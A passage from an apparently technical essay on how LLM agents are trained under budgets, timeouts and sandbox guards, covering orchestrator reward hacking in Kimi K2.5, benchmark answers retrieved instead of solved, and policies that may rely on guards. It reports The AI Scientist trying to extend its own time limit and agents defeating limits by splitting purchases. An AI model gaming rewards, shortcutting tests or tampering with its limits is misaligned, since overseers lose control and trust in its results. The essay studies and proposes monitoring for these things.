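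The paper also checks whether the agent gave up too early. AnySearch got 77 questions wrong that the version without the economy reward got right, and 417 right that the other version got wrong. It had searches left in 41 of the 77 cases, so giving up early explains errors on at most 0.33% of the test set. This is reassuring for short factual questions, but a coding agent has many more ways to save effort, and the tests it skips may matter more than skipped searches.

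The remaining-budget display helped mainly during training. Agents that never had it did worst. Those that had it throughout training but not at test time also did worse than AnySearch, especially with small budgets. Once an agent had completed both training phases, restoring the display didn't improve its results.

This result may not apply to time. An agent can count its past searches because they are in its context, but it can't tell how many seconds a command took unless the platform records this. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested existing models in negotiations that lasted four to six minutes. Agents that were also told the remaining time at every turn did better than agents told only the total time at the start. Agents have the same problem with money, since a command's output rarely includes its price.

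*Timely Machine* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that can call a timing tool to check how much time is left. When the researchers cut the time budget by a quarter, the model completed more tasks on time than Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size, which did not adjust to the shorter budget. On easier mathematics problems, most of its on-time answers were correct, so finishing mattered more there than reasoning for longer.

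*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues against relying on training to keep an agent within budget. A tool's reliability and coverage can change after training, so what the agent learned about the tool's value may be out of date. The paper's alternative, INTENT, leaves the agent's model unchanged and plans at run time, using a second model to simulate what tool calls would return and estimate future costs. This addresses changing conditions, but the simulations take extra computing time, and their estimates can also be wrong. The two approaches can be combined, since an agent trained to spend less can still plan with current prices.

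### Parallel child agents in Kimi K2.5

The hardest budget decision for an agent may be whether to start other agents. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 to make this decision. A main agent, the orchestrator, divides a task into parts and gives them to child agents that work at the same time. Training updates only the orchestrator, while the child agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. If both changed at once, the trainer couldn't distinguish failures caused by a bad plan from those caused by a child agent's mistake.

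The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first part rewards the orchestrator for starting child agents. Without it, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself and never learned when parallel work helps, a problem the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* calls "serial collapse". The last part, r_perf, measures the result of the task.

But the reward for starting children lets the orchestrator raise its score by starting many of them without dividing the task sensibly, which the report calls "spurious parallelism". The second part of the reward counters this by rewarding the orchestrator for subtasks that the children complete. This doesn't solve the problem alone, since an orchestrator could hand out many trivial subtasks that all finish. Moonshot therefore reduced both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training, so that eventually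 only the task result counted.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes this reduction as essential because the orchestrator could otherwise keep collecting the extra rewards by starting too many children. It describes r_parallel as a reward for real gains in speed, while Moonshot calls it a reward for starting children. The survey also says Moonshot hasn't published enough about its data and experiments for others to reproduce the training.

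Moonshot's second guard is a limit on "critical steps". At each stage, it counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest child:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest child)

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start 20 children. If 19 of them take 10 steps each and one takes 100, the stage counts as 101 critical steps, although the agents take 291 steps in total. Splitting the slow child's work evenly between two children would reduce the count to 51. Starting 20 more children on pointless 10-step tasks wouldn't reduce the count, so the orchestrator gains nothing from them.

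It doesn't lose anything either, because the critical-step count stays at 101 while the total rises to 491. Critical steps measure how long a user waits, not how much the work costs. Once the extra rewards reach zero, a useless child matters only if it delays the task or worsens the result.

The tests compared K2.5 alone with K2.5 and its child agents:

| Benchmark | Orchestrator's step limit | Step limit per child | Score alone | Score with children |
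|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 15 | 100 | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (broad information gathering) | 100 | 100 | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's internal benchmark | 100 | 50 | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the parallel version also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. The results don't show how the orchestrator would behave with a different budget, because the prompt Moonshot gives for these tests doesn't mention the step limits and each benchmark used only one set of limits. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from better planning and how much from more work. On BrowseComp, if each of the orchestrator's 15 steps started 20 children and each child used its full 100 steps, the agents would take about 30,000 steps, but only 1,515 would be critical.

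Useful parallel work is hard to measure. *SwarmBench* (2026) records the average number of children running at once, but warns that a high number doesn't mean the parallel work is effective. It also estimates the time saved by comparing the actual duration with the combined time of all model and tool calls. If ten children run the same five-minute search at once, the actual duration is five minutes and the combined time is fifty, so the estimated saving is large even though one child would have been enough. To detect the waste, a trainer would have to run the task again with fewer children and compare both the result and the total cost.

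## How agents adapt to limits, and what happens when the limits change

Engineers use budgets in the prompt and penalties for resource use in the reward to change how an agent works. Memory limits and timeouts also change how it works, although engineers usually set them only to protect machines. A method that needs more than the limit allows will fail, so training makes the agent more likely to use methods that stay within the limit. The agent may then be poorly prepared for a machine with different limits.

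### How a limit favours one method over another

Take an agent that has to fit a statistical model to some data. It can install a large set of data-science libraries, or it can write the calculation itself using only what comes with Python. The success rates here are invented:

| Memory limit | Installing libraries | Writing it from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GiB | 0% | 50% |
| 16 GiB | 70% | 50% |

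Training at 4 GiB favours writing from scratch, and training at 16 GiB favours installing. If the limit then rises from 4 to 16 GiB, the policy still succeeds 50% of the time when it could reach 70%. If the limit instead falls from 16 to 4 GiB, the policy's success rate drops to 0% when it could reach 50%. The second loss is larger, though an agent that notices the memory error and switches methods would avoid much of it.

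A tight timeout favours parallel work, but a tight memory limit discourages it. For example, running a test suite with eight workers instead of one may take an eighth of the time but use eight times the memory.

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), written by Gian Segato. Anthropic ran the same model on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. The strictest setting, 1x, reserved exactly that amount and killed any container that exceeded it, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The loosest setting had no cap.

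| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear change |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising the cap from 1x to 3x reduced errors by 3.7 points but didn't measurably improve the success rate, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Going from 3x to no cap reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had passed, this would explain less than half of the gain. The rest probably came from methods that need a lot of resources, such as installing large packages, starting heavy subprocesses and running memory-intensive tests.

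In one of the benchmark's tasks, which closely resembles the invented example, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others implement the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

Anthropic also varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Chance could explain a difference this small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation above 1.5. With that much noise, a comparison like Anthropic's would have a standard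 error of about one point, even after averaging ten attempts.

These experiments measured the evaluation scores of models that didn't change between attempts, so it remains unknown whether a policy trained at 1x would learn to use fewer resources than one trained without a cap. The results do support the first step of that process, since the limit changed which methods succeeded.

Limits on access can have a larger effect. Cursor, which makes coding tools, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor sealed the repositories' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14. If the restrictions blocked every route to the existing fixes, the model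 solved about three-quarters of those tasks another way. A policy can therefore retain a second method while relying on the first, at least when training hasn't removed it.

### The same patch with a different reward

A limit can also change the reward when the agent's work is identical. Yan and colleagues took the known correct patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and graded each one under 16 combinations of eight settings. The settings included the memory limit, the number of processor cores, network access and the time zone. For 481 patches the verdict never depended on the settings, and for 15 it did. Blocked network access changed the verdict for 11 of these, and processor settings changed it for the other four. (The remaining four patches failed because of faults in the task image or had unreliable tests.)

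None of Amazon's four training campaigns used any of the 15 tasks. If one had, with network access blocked throughout, all eight attempts at an affected task would probably have scored zero, and the group would have provided no training signal. Varying network access between sandboxes in the same group is worse, because a correct patch can then get a negative advantage while an identical one gets a positive advantage.

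The memory and time limits described earlier, which made some correct patches fail, select among tasks as well as methods. With the default limit of 300 seconds on test runs, for example, the policy could earn rewards only on tasks with quick test suites, so it would learn mostly from those. (The SWE-bench Verified campaigns avoided this by setting 1,800 seconds explicitly.)

### The argument that policies come to rely on guards

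A policy might also adapt to the guard itself and never learn to avoid what the guard prevents. The argument has four steps:

1. The guard stops a runaway before it does lasting damage.
2. The reward depends on the final result and doesn't record that the guard had to act.
3. Careful and careless policies therefore score about the same in training.
4. On a machine without the guard, the careless policy does damage.

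*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield, a program that checks each action against a safety rule and replaces unsafe actions. Its example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The trainer has to decide what reward the agent gets if it tries to open the valve at 95 litres. If the agent gets the ordinary reward for whatever the shield did instead, it "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", and the shield has to stay in place after training. The trainer can punish the attempt instead, but that doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

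The second step is plausible for coding agents because their reward usually comes from tests of the finished patch. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example of a reward that misses unsafe behaviour. An agent without a shield learned to cross a grid with lava tiles and reached a reasonable reward, but it kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

### Two policies and one quota

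To see how large the effect could be, suppose two policies each solve 60% of their tasks, but only one checks how much a command will write before running it. The other fills its 20 GB disk quota in 1% of its episodes. It then spends two extra minutes reading the error and deleting the files before it finishes the task.

These two minutes can reduce reward, which would weaken the reliance argument, but only if they push the episode past its time limit. In the LEGO-RL measurements, the agent's work took less than 2,801 seconds in 99% of episodes. If the limit is 3,000 seconds and episodes that fill the disk are otherwise typical, the delay makes fewer than 1% of them late. The careless policy therefore loses at most one episode in 10,000 to the delay.

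A difference of one success in 10,000 is too small to detect from the scores in practice, because distinguishing it from chance would take about 190 million episodes with each policy. Counting how often each policy hits its quota would distinguish them easily, since in 1,000 episodes one would hit it about ten times and the other not at all.

The objection is stronger if recovering from hitting the limit is hard. If the platform deletes the whole sandbox when an agent exceeds its disk quota, the episode scores zero and the careless policy solves 59.4% of its tasks instead of 60%. Training then pushes consistently against filling the disk. A mild guard that returns an error saves more episodes, but it also hides more of the carelessness from training. Masking the affected episodes, retrying them, or otherwise keeping them out of the update hides it too.

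Training can also reward carelessness. Checking sizes before every download takes time and tokens, and if skipping the check raises the success rate even slightly, training favours skipping it. If checking and skipping score exactly the same, training on average favours neither, and a language model may stay careful because it learned good habits before reinforcement learning began.

Now suppose a user runs both policies on a machine with no disk quota. If the user gives the careless agent 20 tasks a day, it starts filling the disk about once every five days. A command that writes 500 MB a second uses up 100 GB of free space in 200 seconds, and other programs then can't save their files.

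A second objection is that the operator should keep the guard in place after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this with a proof about safety filters, which, like shields, override unsafe actions. Under the paper's assumptions, a policy trained without information about the filter, then run with the same filter, eventually performs as well as one trained to account for the safety rules. An operator who keeps the same sandbox and quotas therefore loses little if the policy attempts unsafe actions.

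But the proof holds only with the same filter, and many users don't run an agent in its training sandbox. Docker and Kubernetes don't limit the number of processes in a container by default, so a policy trained with a limit may well run without one. An agent that couldn't spend money in training may also get a cloud account in deployment. Keeping the guard is the best answer when the developer controls the machine, but it doesn't help otherwise.

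### Experiments that removed the guard

The most direct test is to train a policy with a guard, remove the guard, and count the violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested two ways of removing a guard, called a shield. One agent lost its shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes. For another, the trainer applied the shield with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Both agents continued to do well, because the shield had helped them find rewarding behaviour early. The agent that lost its shield gradually still broke the safety rule sometimes, but considerably less than an agent that had never had one.

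This result is evidence against the reliance argument, at least for a policy that is still learning. The agent could discover the consequences of unsafe actions as it lost its shield, but a deployed policy has usually stopped learning. A sudden change at deployment may therefore be more dangerous.

Changing a limit can expose unsafe behaviour even if no guard is removed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) trained a policy to control a cart with a pole balanced on it. The policy was perfectly safe for the length of time it had trained on. When the experiment ran longer, it still earned a good reward but was almost never safe. A coding agent could have the same problem with a slow memory leak. A server that leaks 50 MB a minute would leak 870 MB during a 17.4-minute sandbox lifetime, which may go unnoticed, but it would leak 216 GB over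 three days.

There is also evidence that policies learn to avoid triggering guards. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on training robots with a safety filter, reports that the policy experiences the effects of each intervention and learns to avoid unnecessary ones. This fits the objection about lost time, because a single override can be a major setback in a competitive robot game.

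All of these experiments used small simulated tasks or robots. The results may not apply to language models, which start with far more knowledge about which commands are dangerous. Yan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues describe their guards in detail, but neither team reports running a trained coding agent with the guards removed. The claim that such agents come to rely on their guards is still supported mainly by reasoning rather than direct tests.

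### Adapting to a limit and defeating it

Many adaptations are what an engineer would want. If a build takes 1,200 seconds and commands time out after 300, a sensible agent starts the build in the background, writes its output to a file and checks the file every minute. It might also compile one part of the project at a time. When memory is short, it can use fewer workers or read a large file in pieces.

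The command timeout is meant to stop a hung command from blocking the agent. A background build runs past the timeout but doesn't block the agent, which can still act and can stop the build if it makes no progress. The episode limit still applies. But if the agent never checks the build again, it can run until the sandbox is deleted, when the platform would otherwise have stopped it at the timeout.

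An agent defeats a limit's purpose when it uses up the resource the limit was meant to protect. Splitting one large purchase into many small ones may satisfy a limit on each purchase, but it spends the same amount of money. The clearest case is tampering with a limit or the software that enforces it, as when The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit. The reward is the same for all these behaviours if they lead to a passing patch, so the platform has to enforce limits from outside the sandbox and check what the agent used.

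### Preparing a policy for other limits

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent its limits. An agent that knows it has 4 GiB of memory can choose a method that uses less before it wastes time on a large install. It often can't discover its limits itself, because a container often shows all of the machine's cores rather than just the container's share. In earlier experiments with token budgets, a stated budget had little effect if there was no penalty for exceeding it, but exceeding a memory limit makes the install fail.

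The stated limits also have to be accurate, because an agent that adapts to a wrong limit may choose a worse method than one that doesn't know the limit. Yan and colleagues now compare the declared settings with the actual ones inside each grading sandbox. Of 7,514 stored readings, 116 showed a mismatch between 8 and 16 GiB of memory. In another check, six sandboxes labelled as having no internet access could all reach the internet, because the software that created them had never installed the block.

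Varying the limits during training could prevent a policy from specialising in one setting. A trainer might choose a limit of 4, 8 or 16 GiB at random for each task and state it in the prompt. All eight attempts in a GRPO group need the same limit. If four had 4 GiB and four had 16 GiB, and all eight installed the same large library, the first four might fail and the others pass. Identical behaviour would then get advantages of −1 and +1, which adds noise and no information about whether installing the library was a good choice.

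The lowest limit also has to be high enough for a correct solution to run. A trainer can check this by running each task's known solution at every limit. Amazon's check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, so checking 2,401 tasks at three limits would take about 430 to 1,010 sandbox-hours, or roughly $100 to $230 at Amazon's estimated prices.

The experiment with gradual shield removal suggests that varied limits could help, but the evidence is indirect, and a proper test on coding agents would be expensive. When Yan and colleagues compared two grading systems in six pairs of training runs, with 16 GPUs per run, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rate was almost 4 percentage points wide. An experiment of that size could not reliably detect a one-point benefit from varied limits.

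Logging every triggered guard addresses the reliance argument more directly, because the reward doesn't reflect these events. The Linux kernel counts how often a control group reaches its process limit and how many of its processes the kernel kills for lack of memory. The platform can save these counts at the end of each episode, along with the command that was running and whether the agent recovered. If agents trigger guards more often as training continues, that would be a warning even if the average reward improves.

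The log will contain false alarms. Anthropic's 1x setting killed containers for brief memory spikes, which are weak evidence that the agent was careless. Amazon's sandboxes also have no headroom above their reserved memory, but they normally use so little of that memory that ordinary spikes rarely reach the limit. A trainer could subtract points for every triggered guard, but this can reward failing quickly, as a timeout penalty can. Using the log only to supervise training avoids that problem.

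Developers can test a trained policy under looser limits before releasing it. Anthropic's uncapped run shows the basic method, although it was meant to measure success rates. A test for runaway consumption would run the same tasks at the training limit and at perhaps four times that, and record peak memory, disk use, the number of processes and anything still running at the end. Each sandbox should be a small virtual machine with its own kernel, no access to real paid services, and a fixed outer limit to protect the physical machine.

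Higher consumption in such a test isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a policy with more memory may use it to solve more tasks. Developers should look for use that grows without improving results, especially use that stops only at the outer limit. They should also try longer episodes, because slow leaks take time to appear.

The number of episodes determines which problems such a test can find. If a policy runs away in 1% of its episodes, 300 episodes have a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it runs away once in a million commands and uses 30 commands per episode, a 95% chance requires about 100,000 episodes, which take nearly two days on a system that runs 500 at once. Large training runs produce that many episodes anyway, so for very rare accidents the training log is likely to be more informative than a separate test.
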